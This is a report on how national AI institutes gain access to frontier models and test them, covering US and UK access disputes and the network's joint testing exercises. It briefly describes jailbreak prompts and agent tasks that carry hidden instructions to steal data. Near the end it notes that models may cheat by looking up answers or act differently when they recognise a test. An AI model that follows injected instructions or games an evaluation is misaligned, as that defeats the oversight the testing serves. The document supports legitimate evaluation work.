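| Public website or programming interface | What an ordinary customer can get from the model | Abilities hidden behind refusals and filters |
| Release version with filters that testers can switch off | How much protection the filters add | Abilities hidden behind the model's trained refusals |
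| "Helpful-only" version, without training to refuse harmful requests | How much dangerous help the model could give | How the public version will behave |
| Fine-tuning, meaning further training on chosen examples | Whether more training brings out abilities or removes refusals | What a longer or costlier effort would achieve |
| Downloaded model | Whatever the testers have the skill and computers to draw out | Filters on the developer's own service |
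| Internal test results and talks with the developer's staff | Planned safeguards and ways to get the best performance | Anything the company leaves out |

The helpful-only version is most useful when testers can compare it with the version the public will get. If neither can guide a novice through making a toxin, the safeguards matter little for that risk, at least until someone finds a better way to question the model. If the helpful-only version can do it and the public version refuses, the risk depends on how hard the refusal is to get around, and testers can spend their remaining time on that.

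An institute that can use only the public interface cannot make this comparison. When the model refuses, testers can't tell whether it is unable to answer or its safeguards are blocking the answer. They can try to break the safeguards, but that uses up time, and a failed attempt doesn't prove that a more determined attacker would fail.

Internal information also helps because outsiders may use a new model badly. The developer's staff know which instructions and tools get the best results. If the institute's scores are far below the company's own, something is probably wrong with the set-up.

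### Voluntary agreements

Britain's arrangements date from promises developers made at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In 2024, according to Computer Weekly, the House of Commons science committee was concerned by reports that the institute could not get some models before release.

Access had improved by 2026. Narayan told Parliament on 8 July that the institute was receiving recent core frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). The word "core" allows for exceptions, and the list omits xAI, Meta and all Chinese developers.

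The US centre's first agreements were with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST announced them in August 2024 and said they would give the centre access to major new models before and after release. The announcement included no minimum testing time and no commitment to publish the results. In May 2026 the centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

A company that agrees to such tests gets free work from people with classified knowledge and can tell customers about the tests. It may also hope that cooperation will make a law seem unnecessary. But a company can stop cooperating as soon as the drawbacks outweigh these benefits, and the institute can do little beyond objecting publicly.

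### What the European Union can demand

The EU's AI Act legally requires developers to cooperate instead of relying on their goodwill. Article 91 lets the Commission, acting through the AI Office, demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code. It may do this to investigate a systemic risk, or to judge whether the developer has complied when the documents are not enough. It can also appoint independent experts to do the testing.

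The European Commission can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order the developer to restrict a model or take it off the market. No other member of the network has comparable powers over developers' models.

The duties on developers took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later. Models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission is not yet publicly known to have forced a developer to open a model for evaluation. This is weak evidence of how it will use its powers, because they are four months old and a first request for documents could easily stay confidential.

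These powers are weaker before release than after it. Developers must notify the Commission when a model reaches, or will reach, the computing threshold for systemic risk. Those that signed the safety chapter of the code of practice also promise to report on the model's risks around the time of release. But the Act does not require developers to submit each new model for official testing before they sell it, so Britain's voluntary system, when it works, can give testers a model earlier than the EU's law does.

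### Washington's 30 days

Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* describes how early access works under Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026. A developer may ask whether its unreleased model does well enough on the classified cyber benchmark to count as a covered frontier model. If it does, the developer can give the government access up to 30 days before release. A leaked draft of the order had allowed 90 days, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

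Early access is meant to strengthen cybersecurity as well as allow testing. The White House describes giving it to "trusted partners" so that defenders can find and repair weaknesses before attackers can use the same model. Thirty days would be enough for the first two stages of the British procedure, but probably not for the third.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department took a much blunter measure against Anthropic, imposing export controls on Claude Mythos 5 and its publicly accessible version, Claude Fable 5. The department aimed the controls at foreign users, but Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone, presumably because an online service cannot reliably check every customer's nationality. It restored them on 1 July.

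Meanwhile, OpenAI had restricted the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, at the administration's request. Hours after OpenAI announced this on 26 June, Anthropic said the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by mid-July the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from both developers.

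### Is it licensing?

A licence normally means a company needs permission before it acts and faces a penalty if it acts without it. The White House denies having created a licensing requirement, and the order itself disclaims any power to create one.

Critics on the right and the left think this is no longer true in practice. A 26 June post by the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, called the order "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The foundation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cites the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as proof. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary "in name only" and adds that the administration reportedly finished it in early August but did not publish it.

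Others object mainly to the lack of rules. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in particular companies. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government acted arbitrarily and after the fact. It also suggests that the motive may have been political, because the administration had been feuding with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use of its models. However, the restrictions on OpenAI two weeks later suggest that the feud was not the whole explanation.

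Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), by contrast, argues in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the order contains the makings of a workable system, but criticises it for leaving participation optional. Anthropic has also argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, though not in the way it did in June.

The White House is right about the text of the order, but the critics describe more accurately how the system works for the leading developers. A company that has watched the government force a rival's product off the market will think hard before declining a voluntary review. In September a senior official described review by the US first as "our policy with every new frontier model". But the arrangement lacks the features that make a licence tolerable for the applicant, such as public criteria, a decision deadline and a way to appeal.

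Foreign institutes have a particular interest in the missing text. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments. He raised the question in mid-October, when the British institute had just had several weeks of trouble over such sharing.

### The dispute over British access

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving the UK institute access, although it gave access to similar American organisations. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that the institute had never before missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

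The White House asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to put American reviews first, a request Politico reported on 24 September. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

| Model | Launch | Access for the UK institute before release |
|---|---|---|
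| Recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI | Before July 2026 | Yes, according to Narayan |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | Reportedly no |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September 2026 | Reportedly no; OpenAI declined to comment |

*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) is the source for the last two rows, and it relies on Politico's unnamed sources. The institute had access to at least one of OpenAI's newest models, since it published findings about GPT-6 Astra on 28 September. It may have received that model before the request or after the model's release.

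The interruption is usually said to have lasted 17 days, apparently counting from Politico's report to 11 October, when the Telegraph reported that the White House had changed its mind. Counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1, it lasted almost six weeks. On 12 October the government announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, following work with developers and the US government (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). Any tests of the September models that began then came too late to influence their release.

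Cavanaugh and Camilleri concluded that the institute could no longer take privileged access for granted. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar view the same month. Their report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British law. It points out that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither early access nor action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

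The head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), Blaise Metreweli, went further on 5 December. She called for independent evaluation before release to become an established requirement, as in aviation and medicine, including for open-weight models. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) also reports that she compared the institute's £80 million a year with worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion.

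The next day Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a law requiring independent tests. Most frontier models come from the United States and China, and he argued that if Britain acted alone it might lose access to them, including the ones it needs to defend itself. The government would rather seek common safeguards through its presidency of the G20 in 2027.

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Smith attributes this to regulation, but Britain had no law on frontier testing at the time, so such a law can't explain the British figure. The extra four percentage points in the EU are a rough guide to how many more releases stricter rules might delay or prevent,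 although data protection and competition law could account for some of that difference too.

Compulsion could also make developers less candid with the institute. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends a narrow law on frontier safety but warns that making the AI Security Institute a regulator would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. Parliament could avoid this by giving a separate authority the power to demand a model, as Wählisch suggests for Germany.

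The government has moved some way towards making testing compulsory. On 19 October it proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that, by Smith's account, would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and penalise refusal. A developer could be covered if, for example, an energy company used its model. Smith objected that ministers had introduced such broad powers at the last substantive stage for amendments. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the stated purpose is narrower: to learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Further regulations and consultation with industry would have to follow.

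None of these British powers would have solved September's problem. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations, so Britain could not have threatened to keep it off the British market. And if Britain ordered a company to share a model while the White House asked it to withhold the model, the company would probably obey the American government, which had recently taken two models off the market. A statutory power would be more useful against a developer that wanted British customers and simply preferred not to be tested. For disputes like September's, Britain needs an agreement with Washington on when American reviews end and British ones may begin.

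### Judging a "tested by" claim

A company can truthfully announce that a national institute tested its model while leaving out almost everything a customer needs to know. The announcement should at least identify the version tested, because developers often keep changing a model until shortly before launch and the institute may have examined an earlier one. The model's tools also matter, because testing a model that only answers questions is different from testing an agent with passwords and internet access. eWeek argues that any future British law should make this distinction.

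How to interpret a result also depends on the form of access. If the testers had only the public interface, a good result is mostly evidence about the safeguards. If they had a helpful-only version, an alarming result may be weak evidence of what an ordinary customer could do. A claim about safeguards is more convincing when the testers had both versions and describe how they tried to bypass the safeguards.

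The length of a test gives a rough idea of its depth. In a few days, the institute could run automated tests, but it could not watch novices attempt a dangerous task with the model's help. The test dates also show whether the work ended before release, when the company could still act on the results.

Finally, customers can check whether the institute published its own report, which is much better evidence than a sentence in the developer's launch material, because the developer chooses which findings to mention. The US centre's report on GLM-5.2 gives the date testing ended, the set-up, the scores and the margins of error, so outsiders can challenge its findings. Where the institute has published nothing, "tested by" shows only that some test took place, not that the model did well.

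## Testing the same models in several countries

Two institutes can test the same model competently and still get different scores. In autumn 2024, the British, American and Singaporean institutes gave one model the same school mathematics problems, and their results differed by more than five percentage points because the three teams had run and marked the test differently. The network runs joint testing exercises mainly to find such differences and decide which of them matter.

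### How one model gets two scores

The wording of the prompt is the most obvious source of disagreement. One tester may only ask the question, while another adds worked examples or tells the model to reason step by step. Testers also choose sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. At a high temperature, the same question can get a different answer each time. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' account of its first exercise, reports that even the choice of cloud host can affect the results, as can using a compressed copy of the model.

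Tests of AI agents involve more choices, because the testers also decide which tools the agent gets and how long it may work. They usually set this limit in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. A tight limit can stop an agent that was about to succeed.

Translation also introduces errors. If a translator changes a person's name in the task but leaves it in English in the simulated address book, the agent may fail to find the person, which lowers the score for a reason unrelated to the model's safety or skill. Human graders disagree about borderline cases. Many evaluators now use a second AI model to grade answers, but it makes mistakes of a different kind.

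The number of attempts allowed per task can have a large effect on a model's pass rate. Suppose a model faces 100 hacking tasks. It always solves 40, never solves another 30, and has a one-in-five chance of solving each of the remaining 30 on each attempt. An institute that allows one attempt per task can expect 40 + (30 × 0.2) = 46 successes, a pass rate of 46%.

A second institute allows ten attempts and counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. The chance of failing an uncertain task all ten times is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the model should solve about 27 of those 30 tasks, which raises its pass rate to 67%. Both results are correct, but the first institute measured what an attacker can achieve in one attempt and the second what an attacker can achieve in ten. If the second institute had reported the average over all ten attempts, it would also have got about 46%, so a published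 score needs to be accompanied by both the number of attempts and the counting rule.

Real models also solve a task on some attempts and fail it on others. In one of the hacking tests in the network's third exercise, two models each had ten attempts at each of 79 tasks. One model had mixed results on 45 of the tasks, and the other on 39.

### The joint exercises of 2024 and 2025

The network has published three testing exercises. All three used models that are now long outdated, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

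| | First, October–November 2024 | Second, February 2025 | Third, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading institutes | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore and Japan (languages); United Kingdom (cyber) | Singapore (leaks and fraud); United Kingdom (cyber) |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B); only Mistral Large for cyber | Two unnamed models for leaks and fraud; two more for cyber |
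| Languages | 14, in one of three tests | 10 | 9, for leaks and fraud |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading comprehension, a multilingual test | Up to 699 prompts per language on crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks; two cyber tests | 156 tasks per language on leaks and fraud; 119 hacking tasks |
| Number of tests | Not stated | More than 6,000 newly translated prompts; 800 and 130,000 runs in the cyber tests | About 2,800 runs on leaks and fraud; ten attempts per hacking task at each setting |
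| Disagreement between automated and human graders | Not reported | Up to 18.9%, depending on the language | 15% to 41%, depending on the judge and the language |

The first exercise was a trial run before the network's opening meeting in San Francisco. The three institutes used public tests on Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, and knew that two of the tests were probably too easy for it. This was acceptable because their stated aim was to learn how to test together. Their technical staff met every week.

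In the mathematics test, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American score was 96.4% and the British one 94.8%, but Singapore's was 89.9%. The teams then exchanged code and logs and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to limits on the length of the answers and to the software that extracted the final answer. A model that reaches the length limit before its conclusion, or states its conclusion in a form the software does not recognise, can lose the mark even if its reasoning is sound. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. The British and American scores still differed by 1.6 points, slightly more than their stated margins of error could explain.

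The reading test produced a wider gap, this time because the teams deliberately prompted the model differently, not because of a fault. The British and Singaporean teams gave it basic instructions, and it scored 73.3 and 77.5 out of 100 respectively. The American team spent longer on the prompt, gave stricter instructions and asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the model scored 82.7. A reader comparing only the scores could not have known how much effort each team had put into the prompt.

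Only the American institute ran the multilingual test. The model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. But the worked examples were in English even when the questions were not, so the method may have caused part of the gap. The members concluded that they should involve native speakers in such tests.

### Ten languages and one automated judge

In the second exercise, which tested two AI models, native speakers translated or checked the prompts, Singapore ran them all, and each member's staff marked the answers in the languages they knew. A third model, used as an automated judge, marked the same answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. It names the two models but does not identify which score belongs to which.

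The human graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English. They were weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into ignoring its rules. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave an acceptable answer to only about half of the jailbreak prompts. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

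The automated judge disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15% of the Telugu answers and 10.6% of the Mandarin answers. The rate was 5% or less in four of the ten languages. A shortage of training data cannot fully explain the disagreement, since the rate was highest for Japanese, which has plenty. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), an early summary by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, had singled out languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi.

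The judge and the human grader disagreed most often about answers that began with a warning and then helped anyway. In one prompt, the user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of hair belonging to a named man. The model listed the practical conditions and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted this as factual and suitably cautious, but the human grader rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the test. An institute that relied on the judge alone would have rated the model safer than the human grader did.

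Local law can also change the right answer. Canada's staff translated the prompts into Cantonese for users in Hong Kong but marked the answers as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. That copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so helping was legal there and the prompt, though accurately translated, no longer tested the model's safeguards.

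Vij and colleagues acknowledge that most languages had few graders and that the published results come from a single run in each language, although trial runs in English and Japanese had been consistent. In the cyber part of the exercise, Britain ran one public set of hacking tasks and one that France had developed privately, and Japan and South Korea translated the tasks to see whether the language mattered. The early summary describes the settings in detail but gives no success rates.

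### Agents, fraud and faulty test machines

The third exercise was the network's largest. In one half, AI agents used simulated tools, such as email or a bank account, on tasks that could end in fraud or a leak of private information. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were innocent requests that required the agent to read a file or web page containing hidden instructions to steal something. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the two models handled 46% of the tasks acceptably, on average across the languages, and the other 23%.

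Those scores measure more than safety. An agent could fail an innocent task by refusing it or by being unable to use its tools, and in English about 30% of the innocent tasks failed because the agent could not carry them out. Incompetence could also improve a score. Canada's analysts noticed that one model resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English. They suspected that it followed Farsi instructions less well, which could be mistaken for better safeguards if only the pass rate were considered. They predicted that models would become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable.

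Two automated judges marked the agents' work, and both did worse than the judge in the second exercise, although the tasks and models were different. On average, one disagreed with the human graders in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually too lenient, for example when an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. But in Mandarin both were stricter than the human graders, so evaluators cannot correct for the bias by subtracting a fixed amount.

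France found a possible flaw in the instructions to the judges, which required them to decide whether each task was malicious before marking it, although the testers already knew. France wrote a version without this step, but tried it only as a proof of concept on a different model. The human graders had trouble with the same question and could not always agree, for instance, on whether an agent that sent personal data to a doctor had done anything wrong.

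In the cyber half of the testing, the UK institute, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models on the same hacking tasks and changed one setting at a time. The choice of test mattered most, since both models did far worse on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level tasks, than on the 79 easier ones. Making small changes to the prompt or removing one of the tools made no significant difference.

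On the easier tasks, the average score of "Model E" fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures, while that of "Model F" hardly changed. The closing recommendations in Seah and colleagues and the British summary both swap the two models, but the detailed analysis and charts consistently show that Model E's score fell. The comparison was imperfect because the testers had used other settings to restrict Model F's choice of words, which may have reduced the effect of a high temperature.

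Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million barely helped. Model E used up its allowance on 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, but it was mostly repeating itself. This result no longer holds as a general rule, since the UK institute found in 2026 that higher limits let newer agents solve harder tasks. Based on the result, the testers recommended trying several limits on a comparable model first and setting the final one above the point where extra tokens stop helping, which is still sound advice.

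Some failures were the testers' fault. The instructions for one task named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", and the mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of a fault in the test machine, such as a missing file or a lost connection, in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. A more capable model could have worked around many of these faults, but they probably lowered the scores, and nobody would have noticed them from the pass rates alone.

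*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), an outside study of the network's testing, reports that no fourth exercise had appeared by October 2026. In 2026 the members jointly published guidance instead. The gap is unfortunate because agents have improved a great deal since July 2025, and the members have only tested agents together using models that often could not operate their tools.

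### The British and American tests before release

The UK institute and the US centre have cooperated more closely with each other than the network as a whole has. In late 2024 they jointly tested two American models before their public release: OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The developers had given both institutes access under voluntary agreements.

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The AI Security Institute lists its own account of the test under 18 December, so the public learned the results about two weeks after it got the model. The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) discusses the limits of the results before it describes the methods. It names the model on its title page, so a government could act on the results, which it could not do with a score for an anonymous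 "Model A".

The two institutes do not appear to have published another joint test of an unreleased model since. In July 2026 they published a joint evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K3, but called it a "preliminary assessment" and did not present it as a test before release. It does show that the two teams can still produce a common finding after a change of government in Washington and new names and priorities at both institutes. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announces agreements with both institutes to test the company's frontier models, but these do not amount to a joint test.

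Joint work before release also depends on both governments, and in September 2026 the White House wanted American reviews to come first.

### The guidance of July 2026

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science turned some of these lessons into advice for outside evaluators, such as firms that test models for a government or a business. Its *Best Practice* (2026) covers automated tests written by others. The members chose these tests because a new evaluator will probably start with them.

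Evaluators should first decide why they need the test and exactly what it should measure. For example, "ability to answer graduate-level science questions" is specific enough to guide the choice of a test, but "ability in science" is too vague. They should then read some of the questions, checking that these are neither too easy nor too hard to separate the models and that the models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training. If part of the marking is automatic, people should also mark a representative sample. The second and third exercises are good evidence for this rule.

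The members say that evaluators should always mark every model's answers in the same way, but that whether to use the same prompt for every model depends on what they want to measure. Evaluators should keep the prompt fixed if they are testing how well it works, but may need a different prompt for each model to find out what it can do at its best. This distinction settles the argument over the 2024 reading test fairly well, because the American score was the better estimate of the model's ability, while the British one was closer to what a casual user would get.

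Getting a model to show what it can do is called *elicitation*, and it carries a risk of self-deception. An evaluator who keeps adjusting the prompt until the score rises may end up with one that suits only those particular questions. The network therefore advises dividing the questions into three separate sets:

1. a handful, perhaps two to five, for first experiments;
2. about 70% to 80% for adjusting the prompt and settings;
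3. the remaining 20% to 30% for the final test, which the evaluator should not look at until the adjustments are finished.

With 200 questions, that might mean 4, 146 and 50. A final test of only 50 questions gives a rough answer. If the model gets half of them right, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, more than the gap between the three institutes' reading scores. The members call the percentages a rule of thumb and note that a large collection needs a smaller share for adjustment. Evaluators with a small collection may do better to find more questions than to follow the percentages closely.

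The network recommends that evaluators start with a small batch to catch faults early. It also recommends keeping the complete inputs and outputs of the model and any automated judge, together with the model version, the host, the settings and the exact version of the test code. The three institutes needed such records to find the cause of Singapore's low mathematics score. Evaluators should also compare early results with the developer's published ones, because a host may be running a degraded copy of the model.

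Reading the records can also show that a model cheated, for instance by finding the answers online, or that it recognised it was being tested and behaved differently. The network advises reporting any sign of such recognition, but admits that a model may recognise a test without showing it.

The advice is sensible and detailed enough to use. Its main weakness is that it leaves out agents, attempts to break safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people, and the interpretation of results. Institutes are most likely to disagree in these areas, and mistakes there could be the most dangerous. The AI Security Institute says the members will pay particular attention to agents in their next guidance. For now, the advice only partly helps a company decide whether an AI agent is safe to connect to its email.

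At least one member has shared the guidance with its own public. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources published on 24 July 2026, recommends the guidance to organisations that assess models for governments and businesses.

### Three papers on open questions

In February 2026 the members published a list of points on which they agreed and five questions on which they did not, in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Individual institutes then took up three of the questions.

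Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) starts from the fact that people use products, of which a model is only one part. A bank's chatbot also has instructions, filters and access to customers' accounts, any of which can make it safer or more dangerous. The institute advises evaluators to identify the particular product's risks, build a realistic test environment, and measure both the result and how the system reached it. It recommends using a combination of fixed rules, automated judges and people to mark the tests. This approach is more expensive than a standard test, and the results are harder to compare across countries because no two products are alike.

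Canada's institute considered what evaluators should publish. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from its parent department, ISED, treats good reporting as a condition for informed decisions and oversight. The paper recommends as much openness as possible about a test's purpose and methods, but would withhold material that could help an attacker, such as questions about biological weapons or details of a successful jailbreak. Another institute then cannot fully check the result unless the two institutes have a confidential way to exchange the missing parts.

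France's institute addressed shortages of time, money and expertise. It suggests that evaluators settle which decision a test will inform, start with light tests, go deeper only where those find a signal, and state plainly what they left out. The method suits small institutes, but a light test can miss a danger that appears only after long elicitation, so evaluators should not be reassured about the gravest risks when they find no signal.

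The Canadian department also lists a post by the EU AI Office's safety unit in the same series. One of the two remaining questions is how much freedom evaluators should have to depart from a standard report template, which the members could not agree on in February.

### Shared methods, but not yet shared results

The exercises were not designed to lead to mutual recognition, in which one government accepts another's test result without repeating the test, and they have not done so. In February 2025 the network warned against treating its results as a sign that a system was safe or fit for release. By the third exercise, it had stopped naming the models.

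Adan and colleagues point to a less obvious obstacle, which is that some members can do little to check what they would be accepting. They recorded what each institute did in each exercise and found that the leading institutes always ran models themselves, while Canada and Kenya never did, as far as the published reports show. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the marking scheme. Kiswahili was among the languages in which the automated judges were least reliable. Kenya would have been well placed to notice such errors, but had no control over the judges.

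Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the published reports may understate what the smaller participants did, and that Canada may have been content with its part. They recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. That would be hard for a ministry with no laboratory. Each member could start by rerunning a sample of the tasks in its own language, which would take fewer resources and show whether it could reproduce the leader's results.

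Recognition also requires reports that contain the same information, and the members have not agreed on a template. Their governments also want different things from the network. The US centre took no part in the third exercise, although the testers used its version of Cybench. In February 2026 NIST wrote that the centre wanted international approaches to reflect "gold-standard measurement science", and noted that the emerging consensus already reflected much of the centre's own work. That gives the US government a reason to support common methods, but it does not commit the centre to accepting another country's results.

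Still, limited recognition of each other's results looks achievable. In the 2024 mathematics test, the three institutes removed most of a 6.5-point gap by sharing their code and logs. The British and American teams later reached similar conclusions about GLM-5.2 without working together. For an automated test of a model that anyone can download, an institute could reasonably accept another institute's score if it had the full records and could rerun a few questions.

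Accepting another institute's test results is much harder for agents while automated judges are wrong so often and human graders cannot always agree on what counts as harm. Two institutes could find out how far they are from accepting each other's results by separately testing the same version of an agent, under rules agreed in advance, and publishing both sets of results before discussing them. If the scores differed by more than the stated margins of error, other governments would have good reason to keep running their own tests.

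## How summits created the network and how it is run

Two series of international meetings deal with the testing of advanced AI. National leaders and ministers hold summits, where they sign declarations, while the institutes' scientists and officials hold working meetings to plan tests and agree on methods. The two are easy to confuse because the institutes have sometimes met in the same city as the politicians, who also proposed the network.

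| Date | Place | Who met | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park | Political leaders | Agreement on state-led testing; launch of the UK institute |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul | Political leaders, then ministers | Statement of Intent on a future network |
| 20–21 November 2024 | San Francisco | Institutes | Launch of the network; mission statement |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris | Political leaders | Declaration without American or British signatures |
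| December 2025 | San Diego | Institutes | New name; Britain as coordinator |
| February 2026 | New Delhi | Political leaders; institutes separately | Hosts for the next two summits |
| July 2026 | Seoul | Institutes | First best-practice document |
| 21–22 June 2027 | Geneva | Political leaders | Planned |

The table leaves out some of the institutes' meetings, including the one in Vancouver. Japan's institute counts New Delhi as the network's fifth meeting, while the Swiss hosts count Geneva as the fifth summit, so "the fifth meeting" is ambiguous. "The Seoul meeting" is also ambiguous, since it may refer to the 2024 summit or the 2026 working meeting.

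### From Bletchley Park to San Francisco

The leaders at Bletchley Park did not set up a network, and hardly any institutes existed then to connect. By the following May, four countries had institutes and the EU had its AI Office, according to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank.

The Seoul summit began with a virtual session for heads of government, followed by an in-person meeting of digital ministers, according to the Future of Life Institute. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI* describes the leaders' declaration as mostly a repeat of Bletchley Park. But the leaders also promised to promote cooperation by "nurturing networks" between institutes (paragraph 4 of the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). The declaration had an annex on the subject.

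That annex is the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which ten countries and the EU agreed on 21 May. They expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". They said their cooperation "may include" steps such as sharing information about models, creating evaluations together and monitoring harms and safety incidents.

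The signatories neither committed to launching a network nor established one. They named no founding date and no organisation to do the work, and they didn't specify who the "key partners" were. But the UK government soon announced that the agreement had "committed nations to work together to launch an international network", and the Atlantic Council wrote that the statement "establishes" one.

The institutes themselves launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes six months later in San Francisco. In their mission statement, the network's leaders called it "a forum that brings together technical expertise from around the world". They planned to work on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of other countries.

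The mission statement left out incident monitoring, which was on the Seoul list. Members could still share research and test results "as appropriate", but the statement gave an institute that learned of a dangerous accident no role in warning the others. Britain's proposals of November 2026 made incident reporting a priority again, after the UK institute had a serious incident of its own.

### Paris and the missing American staff

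By the Paris summit in February 2025, political interest had moved to innovation and competition, according to the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab (*AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety*, 2025). JD Vance, the US Vice President, opened by saying "I'm not here to talk about AI safety", CyberScoop reported. The French and Indian co-hosts got China to sign a joint declaration, but the United States and Britain declined (Hallam, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, 2025).

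The US institute's staff had expected to attend, but a few days before the summit three unnamed sources told Reuters that the delegation would include no technical staff from the institute. Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) reports that the administration had also cancelled plans for officials from the Commerce and Homeland Security departments to attend. Lynne Parker and Sriram Krishnan of the White House science office were to go with Vance instead.

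The United States stayed in the network after the exclusion. The draft announcement of its institute's new name, which a source described to Axios in May, still gave the institute the job of engaging with other countries, and in December the institute hosted the members in San Diego. But the other members lost technical contact at a time when nobody knew whether the American institute would survive. They also learned that the US government could keep its experts away from an international meeting at a few days' notice without breaking any rule of the network.

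### The change of name in San Diego

At the San Diego meeting in December 2025, the members confirmed the network's present name, which replaces "AI Safety Institutes" with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science". Britain became Network Coordinator. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the British government explained that the change "reflects long-term priorities and pace of AI development". The members wanted measurement science to keep up with the technology.

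That explains why the new name includes "measurement" better than why it omits "safety". The network had worked on measurement from the start and had run three joint tests under the old name.

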